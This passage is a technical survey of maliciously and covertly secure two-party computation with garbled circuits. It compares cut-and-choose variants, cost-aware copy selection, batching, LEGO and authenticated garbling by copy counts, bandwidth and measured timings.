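- In 127 of them the evaluator opens the bad copy and accuses the garbler.
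- In one, the bad copy is the only one that stays closed, and the garbler succeeds.
- In the other 127, the bad copy stays closed along with at least one good copy. If their outputs conflict, the evaluator receives x and computes the correct result, but it can't accuse the garbler without risking the leak described above.

In the third group the garbler gains nothing and may have unknowingly revealed its own input, but the evaluator hasn't caught it either. Under the strongest version of covert security, a cheater in effect announces its attempt to the trusted intermediary, which reports it with probability ε and otherwise gives the cheater everything it wants. An attempt that ends in neither way therefore has to count as an honest run. The remaining attempts produce 127 accusations for every success, so ε is 1 − 1/128, or 1 − 2⁻⁷.

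A garbler that spoils more than one copy is no more likely to succeed and is more likely to be accused. If it spoils four of the eight, for example, the evaluator opens at least one spoiled copy in 239 of the 255 selections. The case of a single bad copy therefore determines the guarantee.

The majority rule doesn't need this correction. A garbler that spoils too few copies to win the vote cannot succeed. If it spoils enough, either the evaluator opens one of them or the cheat succeeds, so the deterrence factor is 1 minus the escape probability. The same is true if the evaluator opens exactly half and one good closed copy is enough. With eight copies, the deterrence factor is therefore 1/128 below 1 under independent choice and 1/70 below 1 when the evaluator opens exactly half. This gap is smaller than the one between the escape probabilities, 1/256 and 1/70, but it still matters for a target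 of 0.99, which eight copies reach only with independent choice.

A deterrence factor of 0.99 also means something different here than it does when the evaluator opens all but one of 100 copies and reports 99% of garblers that spoil a circuit. In Lindell's protocol with eight copies, a garbler that spoils one circuit succeeds only once in 255 attempts, but it is reported in only about half of them. Anyone setting a penalty for cheating would need to account for this.

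### Having both parties garble

Huang, Katz and Evans (2013), in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose*, independently found another way to make one good copy enough. In their protocol both parties garble s copies, and each opens half of the other's copies and evaluates the rest. A party accepts a value on an output wire only if two conditions hold:

- at least one of the circuits it evaluated gave that value, and
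- at least one of the circuits it built gave that value when the other party evaluated it.

An honest party's circuits are all good, so they never give the other party a wrong value, and a wrong value always fails the second condition. The correct value passes both conditions as long as at least one of the cheater's closed copies is good.

Each party therefore has to verify what the other obtained from its circuits. For each output wire, the garbler picks one secret for the value 0 and another for the value 1. It splits each secret into s shares, any s/2 + 1 of which are enough to recover it, and uses one share as the output label in each copy. The s/2 check copies reveal s/2 shares of each secret, which is one too few. Evaluating a good closed copy supplies the missing share, but only for the value that the copy outputs. A party that knows the secret for 1 must therefore have obtained a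 1. The garbler can test this with a secure comparison, which shows whether the two parties hold the same secret without revealing it.

A cheater has to spoil exactly the s/2 copies that the other party leaves closed, so its chance of success is 1/C(s, s/2). An escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ requires 44 copies from each party, or 88 in total. This is more than twice Lindell's number, but the two parties can work at the same time, and Lindell expects a single execution to take about as long. Both parties can also receive a result without extra work. Huang and colleagues expected their protocol to run up to three times as fast as earlier ones, and their preliminary experiments supported this.

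A third protocol from the same year, by Brandao (2013), also removes the need for a majority of good copies. Nielsen and Orlandi's *Cross&Clean* groups all three under the name "forge-and-lose". In Lindell's version, a garbler that forges an output loses the secrecy of its input.

### How many copies each rule needs

The table gives the smallest number of copies needed for each detection probability. The last column is for an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰.

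| Rule | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 0.99 | ε = 0.999 | δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open all but one | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| Open half, take the majority of the rest | 2 | 10 | 22 | 34 | 128 |
| Open about three-fifths, take the majority of the rest | 2 | 9 | 19 | 29 | 125 |
| Both parties garble and open half (copies per party) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 44 |
| Open each copy with probability 1/2, one good closed copy is enough | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 40 |

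The last row uses Lindell's formula for the deterrence factor, except for the final entry, which is his count for security against malicious adversaries. Reaching a deterrence factor of 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰ would take 41 copies. For the two majority rules, the final column gives the published counts, and the other entries are calculated from the formula C(e, b)/C(s, b).

For ε = 0.99, Lindell reports 100 copies for opening all but one, 24 for opening half and taking a majority vote, and 8 for his own protocol. The table has 22 instead of 24 because an odd number of closed copies can't produce a tie. With 22 copies, 11 stay closed and the garbler has to spoil six. With 24 copies, 12 stay closed, but six bad ones are still enough for a tie. The two extra copies therefore raise the escape probability from 0.62% to 0.69%.

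If a detection probability of 1/2 is enough, every rule needs two copies, so the more complex rules bring no benefit. At 0.9, a majority vote saves at most one copy compared with opening all but one, while Lindell's protocol halves the number. The rules differ much more at higher probabilities. Going from 0.9 to 0.99, or from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the number of copies by ten if the evaluator opens all but one, but adds only ten to twelve copies with a majority vote and three with Lindell's protocol.

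### What the counts leave out

Evaluating several copies gives the garbler a new way to cheat, because it could enter a different input in each one. For some functions, this would reveal information about the evaluator's input, as shelat and Shen note. The parties must therefore run a consistency check that a protocol with only one closed copy doesn't need.

In Lindell and Pinkas's 2007 protocol, this check takes s²ℓ commitments, where ℓ is the length of the input in bits. An implementation with s = 160 and ℓ = 128 had to send 3,276,800. Their later protocol replaces these commitments by having the garbler derive each label on its own input wires from a number of the form g^(a·r). Here a depends on the wire and the bit, r depends on the copy, and g is a public number chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out the exponent from the result. The garbler publishes g^a for every wire and bit,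 and g^r for every copy. With 128 copies and 128 input bits, these 384 published values fix all 32,768 labels. To open a copy, the garbler reveals its r. For the closed copies, it proves that each wire has the same a in every copy, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

The oblivious transfers also become more complicated. Lindell and Pinkas introduced a transfer that gives the evaluator both labels in the check copies and one label in the others. The evaluator then gets its labels for checking and for evaluating from the same transfer, so a garbler that supplies invalid labels has in effect spoiled the copy. Aumann and Lindell split each input bit into shares, which this transfer makes unnecessary. In shelat and Shen's protocol, the garbler instead reveals the randomness it used in the transfers for each check copy.

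The second computation that Lindell's protocol adds has its own garbled circuits and relies on the majority rule, so it needs about three times as many copies as the main computation. For ε = 0.99, the parties garble the main circuit 8 times and the second computation's smaller circuit 24 times. For a 128-bit result, a straightforward version of the smaller circuit would have 20,481 gates that need encryption. Lindell reduces this to one such gate for each bit of the garbler's input, or 128 gates for a 128-bit input, however large the main circuit is. He estimates that his protocol is faster than one with three times as many copies whenever the main circuit has more than 192 gates. For the two firms' single AND gate, the second computation would take far more work than it saved.

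Lindell's comparison of his protocol with Lindell and Pinkas's, for an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, shows the effect of these extra steps. The task is to compute AES, a standard encryption function, with a circuit of 6,800 gates.

| | Majority rule | One good copy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the main circuit | 125 | 40 |
| Symmetric encryptions | 11,050,000 | 3,749,600 |
| Fixed-base exponentiations | 224,000 | 309,120 |
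| Bits sent | 449,640,000 | 177,725,440 |

The number of copies falls by 68% and the number of bits sent by 60%, but the number of fixed-base exponentiations, public-key operations that compute g^a with the same g each time, rises by 38%. That number depends on the length of the inputs and the number of copies, not on the size of the main circuit, so the overall saving gets closer to the reduction in copies as the circuit grows.

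## What does each extra copy cost?

Each copy counts as one unit in the last section's tables, but check copies and evaluation copies use different amounts of bandwidth and computation. The evaluator needs every gate of an evaluation copy to run it. For a check copy, it only has to confirm that the garbler built the circuit correctly, which it can do without receiving the circuit.

### Sending a hash instead of the circuit

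The short seed from which the garbler generated a circuit is enough to rebuild it. Goyal and colleagues built a two-party protocol on this in 2008:

1. The garbler picks t seeds, garbles one circuit from each, and sends the evaluator only a hash of each circuit.
2. From a second set of t seeds, it derives the commitments to the input labels, and sends hashes of those too.
3. The evaluator picks one copy to keep closed.
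4. The garbler reveals both seeds for each of the other t − 1 copies. The evaluator garbles those circuits again, hashes them, and compares the results with the hashes it already has.
5. The garbler sends the remaining circuit in full, along with its commitments. The evaluator checks these against their hashes and runs the circuit.

The hash function must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise the garbler could prepare a good circuit and a bad one with the same hash, and wait until step 3 to decide which to use.

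The oblivious transfers also shrink. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the evaluator collects its labels for all t copies at the start. Goyal and colleagues noticed that the security proof only requires the parties to reach the point where the evaluator can no longer change its input but the garbler can still choose what to send. In their protocol, the parties pause the transfers there and finish them once they know which copy stays closed, using only that copy's labels.

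Together these changes reduce the communication from O(t|C| + tsm) to O(|C| + sm + t), where |C| is the size of the circuit, m is the length of the input in bits, and s is the number of shares per input bit (which Aumann and Lindell call m). Because t no longer multiplies |C| or sm, an extra copy adds three hashes and two seeds to the communication, however large the circuit is.

The amount of computation doesn't fall. The garbler still garbles t circuits, and the evaluator garbles t − 1 of them again. For ε = 0.9, that is 19 garblings, compared with one in the semi-honest protocol.

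Hashing also helps protocols that evaluate several copies. If the evaluator opens half of them, hashing can save at most half the traffic, because the other half must still be sent in full. Goyal and colleagues saved more by also changing the number of copies and the share that the evaluator opens. Compared with an earlier protocol by Mohassel and Franklin at the same probability of undetected cheating, their version reduced communication by a factor of about 12 for a 256-gate circuit that compares two integers, and by at least 30 for a 4,383-gate circuit that finds the median of two sorted lists. Larger circuits gain more because a hash has the same length however large the circuit is.

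With more than two parties, each extra copy again takes a lot of work. Goyal and colleagues give a protocol for n parties that protects each of them even if all the others collude. No single party can be trusted to garble the circuit, so all n produce it together by running a semi-honest protocol in which each contributes part of every label. They run t sessions of this protocol, then reveal the randomness they had committed to for all but one session and recompute what everyone should have sent in the opened sessions. The messages in a session depend on one another, so the parties have to complete all t sessions before they can open any.

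The communication is O(n³ts|C|) bits for ε = 1 − 1/t, where s is now the length of a seed. This is roughly t times the communication needed to generate one circuit with semi-honest parties. Going from ε = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the traffic by ten, whereas with two parties it would add only 90 sets of hashes and seeds. Doubling the number of parties, n, multiplies the traffic by eight.

### The cost ratio between evaluating and checking

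Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*, express the difference as a ratio r, the cost of an evaluation copy divided by that of a check copy. For bandwidth, they assume a compact garbling method that takes 256 bits per gate. A check copy requires a 256-bit hash and a 128-bit seed, or 384 bits. The AES circuit has 6,800 gates that need encryption, so r is 6,800 × 256 / 384, or about 4,533.

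| Computation | Gates that need encryption | r for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| AES, one block | 6,800 | 4,533 |
| Multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers | 4,300 | 2,866 |
| One hidden access to a memory of a million 32-bit numbers | 350,000 | 233,000 |
| Sorting a million 32-bit numbers | 6.3 billion | 4.2 billion |

Suppose two parties want to compute AES with ε = 0.99 by opening 99 of 100 copies. The evaluation copy takes about 1.74 million bits, and the 99 check copies take about 38,000 bits in total. The checks add only 2.2% to the circuit bandwidth, but the garbler has to garble 100 circuits and the evaluator has to rebuild the 99 check circuits.

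Lindell's protocol, in which one good closed copy is enough, reaches the same ε with eight copies. About four of them stay closed, and the garbler must send those in full even if it sends only hashes and seeds for the rest. The protocol therefore uses less than a twelfth as many copies as the 100-copy protocol but nearly four times the bandwidth, not counting the second computation it also needs.

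For computation, r can fall below 1. Nielsen and Orlandi count calls to the underlying encryption function. With the same compact garbling method, garbling a gate takes four calls, checking it takes four, and evaluating it takes two. Across both parties, a check copy therefore takes eight calls per gate and an evaluation copy takes six, provided the garbler stores the circuits instead of garbling them again before sending. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring r on the actual machines and network before each run and using it to choose the number of copies.

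### The cut-and-choose game

Zhu and colleagues treat the choice of copies as a game between the garbler and the evaluator. The total number of copies, n, is public. The garbler decides how many to spoil, b, and wins if it cheats without the evaluator noticing. The evaluator decides how many to leave closed, and keeps this number secret until the garbler has committed to all the copies. It can pick the number at random, so its strategy is a list of probabilities x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, where xᵢ is the probability of leaving exactly i copies closed.

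If checking a copy costs one unit, the expected cost is

n + (r − 1) · Σ i·xᵢ

because each closed copy costs r − 1 units more than a check copy would. The evaluator wants the lowest cost at which no choice of b gives the garbler more than a δ chance of winning. When one good closed copy is enough, a garbler that spoils b copies wins only if the evaluator leaves exactly b closed and they are the same ones. The condition is therefore

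x_b / C(n, b) ≤ δ for every b.

Under the majority rule, the garbler wins if the evaluator opens none of the b bad copies and they make up at least half of those left closed. The condition then adds up all the numbers of closed copies for which this can happen:

Σ xᵢ · C(n − b, i − b) / C(n, i) ≤ δ for every b, where the sum runs from i = b to min(2b, n).

The cost and the conditions are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly even with thousands of copies. Zhu and colleagues solve it for successive values of n and keep the lowest-cost solution.

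The version in which one good copy is enough can be solved by hand. Closed copies use a lot of resources, so the evaluator should leave as few closed as it can, as often as the condition allows. For r = 100 and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰, the best total is 180 copies. There are about 43 billion ways to choose six copies out of 180, so the evaluator can leave exactly six closed with a probability of up to 43 billion / 2⁴⁰, or 3.95%. The limit is 0.14% for five and far less for four or fewer. The other 95.91% of the time, the evaluator leaves seven closed. With probability 2⁻⁴⁰, it opens all 180 and has none left to run.

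The expected bandwidth is 180 + 99 × 6.96, or about 869 units. Lindell's 40 copies, with half closed, would use 20 × 100 + 20 = 2,020 units. The new strategy uses 57% less bandwidth by garbling four and a half times as many circuits.

Under the majority rule with the same r and δ, the best total is 514 copies. The evaluator leaves 13 closed 94.73% of the time, 11 closed 4.86% of the time, and other odd numbers closed the rest of the time. It never leaves an even number closed, because that would allow a tie. This saves 65.3%, mostly by opening more copies and closing fewer. Picking the number at random also helps, because a garbler that knew it was 13 would spoil exactly seven copies. Zhu and colleagues put this benefit at only 1% to 11% for r up to 100, and they use a fixed number for larger r.

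The savings grow with r. For r between 5,000 and a billion, the majority rule needs 6 to 16 times less bandwidth than it does with the traditional settings. When one good copy is enough, the saving reaches about tenfold at r = 70 million, which is roughly the ratio for comparing two 1,000-character strings by edit distance. In *Cost-Aware Cut-and-Choose Games with Applications in Cryptography and Prefix-Free Codes*, Zhu and Huang (2017) later let the evaluator hide the number of checks as well. That version has infinitely many strategies, but they prove that the best one for any fixed r uses a limited number of checks, and they give a fast way to find it.

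The same conditions apply to lower detection probabilities. If δ = 1/100 and at least one copy must stay closed, the evaluator can leave exactly one closed with a probability of at most n/100, and must otherwise leave two or more. Each extra check copy adds one unit of circuit bandwidth but reduces the expected number of closed copies by 0.01, which saves (r − 1)/100 units. If r is above 101, adding check copies therefore lowers the expected bandwidth until there are 100 copies in total, when the evaluator always leaves just one closed. For every computation in the table above, opening 99 of 100 copies reaches ε = 0.99 with the least circuit bandwidth.

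### The ratio in time

Check copies still take time, even when they use thousands of times less bandwidth than evaluated copies. Zhu and colleagues ran a circuit with 31 million gates between two rented Amazon servers. Checking a copy took 13.9 seconds at every network speed, because so little data crosses the network. Sending and evaluating a copy took 24.1 seconds at 1 Gbps, 103.5 seconds at 100 Mbps and 818 seconds at 10 Mbps. The garbler had to garble each circuit twice, once to hash it and again to check or send it, because circuits of this size are too large to store. The table gives the resulting r and how much faster each type of protocol became when Zhu and colleagues chose the number of copies to suit r.

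| Network | r for time | Speed-up, majority rule | Speed-up, one good copy enough | Speed-up, batched checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 1.37 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 Mbps | 4.22 | 26% | 13% | 14% |
| 10 Mbps | 29.9 | 106% | 76% | 41% |

For a circuit of this size, r for bandwidth would be about 20 million. On a fast local network, counting all copies equally is therefore close to correct for time but completely wrong for bandwidth. r for time was low partly because the hash function was slow. Zhu and colleagues think a hash that uses the processor's built-in encryption instructions could raise it by up to 100 times.

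Sending only hashes at first can also add rounds of messages. In one protocol that Zhu and colleagues discuss, the garbler sends everything, including all the circuits, in a single message. To save bandwidth, it would have to send the hashes, wait to learn which copies stay closed, and then send those copies. On a connection with long delays, the extra rounds could cancel out some of the gain for a small circuit.

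### Spreading the checks over many runs

If the parties plan to compute the same function many times, they can check circuits for all the runs at once. This is known as batching. Lindell and Riva, in *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings*, describe the following procedure for N runs:

1. The garbler garbles a large number of circuits, M.
2. The evaluator opens a random share of them and stops if any is bad.
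3. It deals the rest at random into N buckets of B circuits each.
4. The parties use one bucket for each run. An adapted version of Lindell's protocol gives the right result if at least one circuit in the bucket is good.

To cheat, the garbler needs every bad circuit to survive the check and at least one bucket to contain nothing but bad circuits. If it spoils only a few, they will almost certainly end up in different buckets. If it spoils many, the evaluator will probably open one. With b bad circuits and m = NB left closed, Lindell and Riva show that the garbler succeeds with probability at most

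C(M − b, m − b)/C(M, m) × N × C(b, B)/C(m, B).

The first fraction is the probability that the check misses all b bad circuits. The rest is an upper limit on the probability that some bucket is entirely bad.

For 1,024 runs, 7,229 circuits are enough for an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The evaluator opens 15% of them and deals the rest into buckets of six. According to the formula, the garbler's best strategy is to spoil about 40 circuits. The check misses all 40 about 0.15% of the time, and even then the chance that at least one bucket is entirely bad is only about 5 in 100 billion. The 2⁻⁴⁰ limit applies to the probability of a successful cheat in at least one of the 1,024 runs.

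| Number of runs | Share of circuits checked | Bucket size | Circuits garbled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 11 | 20 |
| 32 | 25% | 10 | 13.34 |
| 1,024 | 15% | 6 | 7.06 |
| 1,024 | 35% | 5 | 7.69 |
| 1,024 | 90% | 4 | 40 |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 4 | 4.08 |

A single run needs 40 circuits for the same escape probability. Batching ten runs halves the number per run, and batching about a thousand brings it below eight. Huang, Katz and colleagues found the same method independently, but their evaluator always checks half of the circuits. Lindell and Riva show that this is usually more than necessary.

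The three rows for 1,024 runs again show the trade-off between checking and evaluating. Buckets of six need the fewest circuits, but the garbler must send six in full for each run. With buckets of four, the garbler garbles more than five times as many circuits but sends a third fewer in full. Zhu and colleagues found that adjusting batched protocols to the cost ratio in this way improved bandwidth by roughly 20% to 80%.

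Smaller buckets also help when the parties want a quick answer. The parties can garble and check everything before either has an input, then evaluate only one bucket when the inputs arrive. Lindell's second computation, which recovers a cheating garbler's input, can be batched too. It needs buckets of 12 for 1,024 runs, because most of the circuits in each bucket must be good. That takes 24 of its smaller circuits per run instead of about 125.

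### Checking gates instead of circuits

Batching requires many runs of the same function, but a single large circuit already contains many copies of the same gate. In 2009, Nielsen and Orlandi proposed LEGO, a protocol that applies the method to individual gates. The garbler garbles a large number of gates separately, the evaluator checks some of them, and the parties divide the rest into buckets. Each bucket acts as one gate, and the parties connect the buckets to form the circuit.

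For an escape probability of 2^(−κ), the number of garbled gates needed per circuit gate is proportional to κ / log |C|, where |C| is the number of gates in the circuit, so it falls as the circuit grows. Lindell and Riva's figure for 1,048,576 buckets suggests that a circuit with a million gates would need only about four garbled gates per gate. This assumes that one good gate per bucket is enough and that the evaluator recognises every bad gate it checks. Some versions need more garbled gates because the evaluator can miss bad ones. Zhu and colleagues give a detection probability per checked gate of only 1/4 for a later version called MiniLEGO, and 1/2 for another.

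The original LEGO protocol also required much more computation than its number of gates suggests, because it needed public-key operations for every gate. An ordinary garbled circuit needs them only for the inputs. Later versions of LEGO no longer needed them for every gate.

In all these protocols, a smaller escape probability requires more copies. Nielsen and Orlandi's later protocol, *Cross&Clean*, avoids this when both the circuit and the number of runs are large. Each party garbles a quarter more circuits than there are runs, and the other party checks that extra quarter. This leaves at most a small number of bad circuits, and that number doesn't grow with the number of runs. The parties evaluate the unchecked circuits in both directions, then use a slower protocol secure against malicious adversaries to recompute the few results that may be missing. If any results still differ, a final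 comparison gives the honest party the cheater's key.

Nielsen and Orlandi calculate that garbling, checking and evaluation take between 2.5 and 2.8 times as much computation as the semi-honest protocol, however small the chance that a cheat goes undetected. They describe the result as theoretical and didn't try to make the other steps efficient. Those steps add a fixed overhead that becomes negligible only when spread over at least as many runs as the circuit has gates.

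### The measured price of a low detection probability

Most of these figures count circuits or bits for an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. For covert security, the best available timings come from a 2019 protocol by Hong, Katz and colleagues. *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, by Liu, Lai and colleagues, describes it as the fastest two-party protocol that lets the evaluator prove cheating to outsiders. The evaluator opens all copies but one, and fetches the seeds of the check copies by oblivious transfer, as in the first of Damgård and colleagues' compilers.

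With two copies, and therefore ε = 1/2, this protocol takes only 20–40% longer than the best semi-honest protocols based on garbled circuits. Liu and colleagues also report timings for eight copies, or ε = 0.875, on a circuit that computes the hash function SHA-256:

| Protocol | Local network | Wide-area network |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | 38.04 ms | 1,080 ms |
| Covert, ε = 0.875 | 71.31 ms | 2,436 ms |
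| Malicious | 611.7 ms | 17,300 ms |

Security against malicious adversaries takes about 16 times as long as not checking. The covert protocol, which catches seven out of eight cheats, takes only about twice as long as not checking, even though it needs 15 garblings instead of one. Garbling must therefore be a small part of the total time for a circuit of this size, and more of the time must go to work such as the oblivious transfers and sending the evaluation copy.

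This advantage disappears at higher values of ε. If the whole difference between the first two rows came from the seven extra copies, each would add about 4.8 ms on the local network and 194 ms on the wide-area one. A hundred copies, for ε = 0.99, would then take about half a second locally and 20 seconds over the wide-area network. By this rough extrapolation from one circuit, ε = 0.99 would take about as long as the malicious protocol in the table, which leaves almost no chance of a successful cheat. Liu and colleagues say that going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the protocol use ten times the resources, which would be right for circuits large enough that garbling takes up most of the time.

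Liu and colleagues reduce what an uncaught cheater gains, rather than adding copies to raise ε. In their protocol, each party garbles circuits for the other and evaluates one, and then they securely test whether the two results match. A bad circuit can make the test fail but can't make the honest party accept a wrong result. Beyond its own output, a cheater can learn only whether the test passed, which is one bit.

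Running the earlier protocol in both directions would double the work. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the parties generate their circuits from shared seeds. For ε = 0.9 there are 11 seeds, and each party learns ten of them without knowing which one the other lacks. Nine of the circuits each party garbles are therefore ones the other should have garbled too, so each party can check the other's work against its own circuits without extra garbling. The total is 22 garblings and evaluations, compared with 20 in the 2019 protocol. Liu and colleagues infer from this count that the two protocols run at about the same speed, but they give no timings of their own.

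## Is near-certain detection still expensive without cut-and-choose?

Cut-and-choose protocols need extra copies of the circuit because the evaluator can't tell a good row of a garbled table from a bad one. Authenticated garbling, which Wang, Ranellucci and Katz introduced in 2017, lets the evaluator check each row while decrypting it. The two parties prepare a single circuit together and attach an authentication code to every hidden value. A garbler that alters a value has to guess a secret key to make the code match, so the evaluator catches the change with overwhelming probability and needs no extra copies.

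Heath explains that the codes alone would still allow selective failure, because a garbler could spoil one row and watch whether the evaluator stops. The protocol therefore also hides from the garbler which row belongs to which input.

### One AND gate, step by step

At the start, the evaluator picks a secret random string Δ. To authenticate a bit b that the garbler holds, the evaluator picks a random key K, and the garbler obtains the tag M = K ⊕ b·Δ. The tag is K if b is 0 and K ⊕ Δ if b is 1, so the garbler can get it by oblivious transfer without revealing b. When the garbler later discloses b, it also sends M, and the evaluator checks that M equals K ⊕ b·Δ. To claim the opposite bit, the garbler would need to send M ⊕ Δ, which requires guessing Δ. If Δ is ρ bits long, the guess succeeds with probability 2^(−ρ), and ρ is usually 40. The garbler has its own Δ for authenticating the evaluator's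 bits.

The XOR of two tags is a valid tag for the XOR of the two bits, under the XOR of the two keys, so the parties can XOR authenticated bits without exchanging messages.

In the preprocessing phase, before either party needs its input, the two parties give every wire a random mask bit. Each party holds one authenticated share of the mask. The mask is the XOR of the two shares, so neither party knows it. Suppose an AND gate has masks p and q on its input wires and r on its output wire. The parties also need authenticated shares of the product p·q, which are harder to produce because neither party knows p or q.

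In the online phase, the parties work with masked values, each of which is the real bit XOR its mask. The garbled table has one row for each pair of masked inputs u and v, and that row has to give the masked output:

(u ⊕ p)·(v ⊕ q) ⊕ r = u·v ⊕ u·q ⊕ v·p ⊕ p·q ⊕ r

Within a row, u and v are fixed, so the right-hand side is an XOR of bits that the parties already share. Each party can compute its share of all four rows alone. The garbler encrypts its shares and their tags under the input labels, as in an ordinary garbled gate, and sends them to the evaluator.

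For the two firms that may want to merge, suppose p = 1, q = 0 and r = 1:

| Masked inputs (u, v) | Real inputs | AND | Masked output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The garbler's firm is unwilling and the evaluator's is willing, so the real inputs are 0 and 1. Each party learns the mask on its own input wire and announces its masked bit, which is 1 for both. A masked bit reveals nothing about the real one, so the garbler can send the two matching labels. The evaluator decrypts the last row, checks the tag, and combines the garbler's share with its own to get the masked output, 1. In a larger circuit, it would also assemble the output label from shares and move on to the next gate. Here the garbler opens its share of r, again with a tag, and the evaluator computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

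The garbler can't turn this gate into an OR gate, because it would have to change bits whose tags it can't forge. It could still spoil a row and see whether the evaluator stops. But the evaluator's masked bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever its real bit is, so the chance of hitting the spoiled row is the same for a willing firm and an unwilling one. The evaluator can therefore stop openly, which it can't do when it takes a majority vote among several copies.

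### How the communication fell

The size of the garbled circuit in authenticated garbling depends on κ, the length of a wire label (usually 128 bits), and ρ, the length of a tag (40 bits here). In 2017, each AND gate took 4κ bits for the labels and 4ρ for the tags, or 672 bits. A year later, Katz and others made the method work with half-gates, a semi-honest technique that takes 2κ bits per AND gate. They also replaced the separate tags with a single check. After evaluating the whole circuit, the evaluator sends the masked bit of every wire to the garbler, and the two verify all the gates together. These changes reduced the garbled circuit to about 257 bits per AND gate.

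Preprocessing still took far more. The parties produced triples of shared bits p, q and p·q by a fast method that let a cheater guess one of the other party's bits, which the other party would notice only if the guess was wrong. They therefore dealt the triples into random buckets, as in batched cut-and-choose, and combined each bucket into one triple that leaked only if every triple in the bucket did. With buckets of three, preprocessing took 13κ + 8ρ bits per gate, or 1,984 bits.

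Newer methods let the parties expand short seeds into long runs of authenticated random bits, at less than half a bit of communication each. Their security assumes that it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations over bits when some of the answers are wrong, a problem known as learning parity with noise. Dittmer, Ishai and colleagues, in *Authenticated Garbling from Simple Correlations*, built on these methods in 2022. They noticed that the evaluator's shares of the masks don't all have to be independent:

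- If the garbler spoils at most ρ gates, the evaluator's stopping reveals nothing as long as any ρ of its shares look random together.
- If it spoils more, the evaluator is almost certain to stop, whatever its input.

A short random string can therefore generate the evaluator's shares for the whole circuit. But the garbler must no longer see the masked values, because the masks now contain too little randomness to hide the real values. This rules out the efficient final check from 2018.

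*Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways to avoid this. One runs the computation twice and compares the wire values. The other runs it once and combines the tags of all the gates into a single check. The table gives the paper's comparison for κ = 128 and ρ = 40. Rounds are messages back and forth before and after the inputs arrive, excluding those that produce the raw random bits.

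| Protocol | Bits per AND gate, busier direction | Bits per AND gate, both directions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gates, semi-honest | 2κ = 256 | 2κ = 256 | 1 + 2 |
| The 2018 protocol with newer preprocessing | 5κ + 7 = 647 | 8κ + 14 = 1,038 | 4 + 4 |
| Dittmer and colleagues | 2κ + 8ρ + 1 = 577 | 2κ + 8ρ + 5 = 581 | 7 + 2 |
| Cui and colleagues, two executions | 2κ + 5 = 261 | 4κ + 10 = 522 | 8 + 3 |
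| Cui and colleagues, one execution | 2κ + ρ + 3 = 299 | 2κ + ρ + 5 = 301 | 8 + 2 |

The 2κ + 5 figure is only 2% above the semi-honest figure, but it applies to a network that carries traffic in both directions at once. If the two directions share capacity, the single execution is better, at 301 bits, or 18% above semi-honest half-gates. Cui and colleagues give the same two results in the 2025 journal version.

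By comparison, the 20 or so closed copies in Lindell's 40-copy protocol take 20 × 256 = 5,120 bits per gate, 17 times as much. Batching 1,024 runs with buckets of six still takes 1,536 bits per gate for each run.

Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole* also lowered the semi-honest baseline to 1.5κ + 5 bits per AND gate, or 197 bits at κ = 128. Cui and colleagues report that nobody has found an authenticated version of this scheme. Relative to the new baseline, near-certain detection adds 53% rather than 18%.

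*Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces communication further. It starts from a semi-honest protocol that sends one bit per gate, and adds authentication for at most one more. The protocol relies on the hardness of a lattice problem, ring learning with errors, and also assumes that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts data derived from its own key. Sending two bits per gate instead of 301 would make bandwidth almost irrelevant. But lattice encryption takes much more computation than the hash calls in ordinary garbling, so sending fewer bits may not make the protocol faster.

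*Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates* (Khambhati, Vural and colleagues, 2025) speeds up one common operation, multiplying every bit of one string by every bit of another. For strings of n and m bits, separate AND gates take communication proportional to n·m. A tensor gate handles short strings with communication proportional to n + m, and the parties split longer strings into short pieces. For two seven-bit strings, n + m is 14, while n·m is 49. One of the paper's protocols keeps the garbled circuit as small as the semi-honest version and confines the extra work to preprocessing. That protocol needs only a suitable hash function and a few initial oblivious transfers. The paper reports savings in both communication and running time for integer and matrix multiplication.

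### Is malicious security still "substantially more expensive"?

In their December 2025 survey, De Viti and colleagues write that maliciously secure garbled circuits still require substantially more resources than semi-honest ones. They base this on cut-and-choose with at least 40 circuits, or fewer per run if the parties batch many runs. They benchmarked Yao's protocol only in its semi-honest form, so they didn't measure the gap. Their statement is right for cut-and-choose but out of date for the amount of communication in authenticated garbling.

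The running time of garbled circuits depends heavily on communication. Yao's protocol ran much faster when De Viti and colleagues raised the network capacity from 1 to 20 gigabits per second. A protocol that sends 18% more bits should therefore be only slightly slower on a slow link, provided the circuit is large. The per-gate figures average a fixed setup over many gates, so the setup adds more per gate in a small circuit.

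Near-certain detection takes more rounds of communication: ten for the single-execution protocol, compared with three for half-gates. Eight of the ten happen before the inputs are needed, so parties that can prepare in advance won't notice the delay, but two parties that meet once over a slow connection will.

There is less evidence on computation. Authenticated garbling needs one garbled circuit, but the parties must also generate and check the masks and products. The 2017 protocol ran the AES circuit in under 17 milliseconds. Yet in the SHA-256 timings given earlier, the malicious protocol was far slower than the semi-honest one. Part of that difference may come from setup, which would take a smaller share of the time in a larger circuit. Both measurements predate the protocols with the lowest communication, so neither shows how much time near-certain detection adds today.

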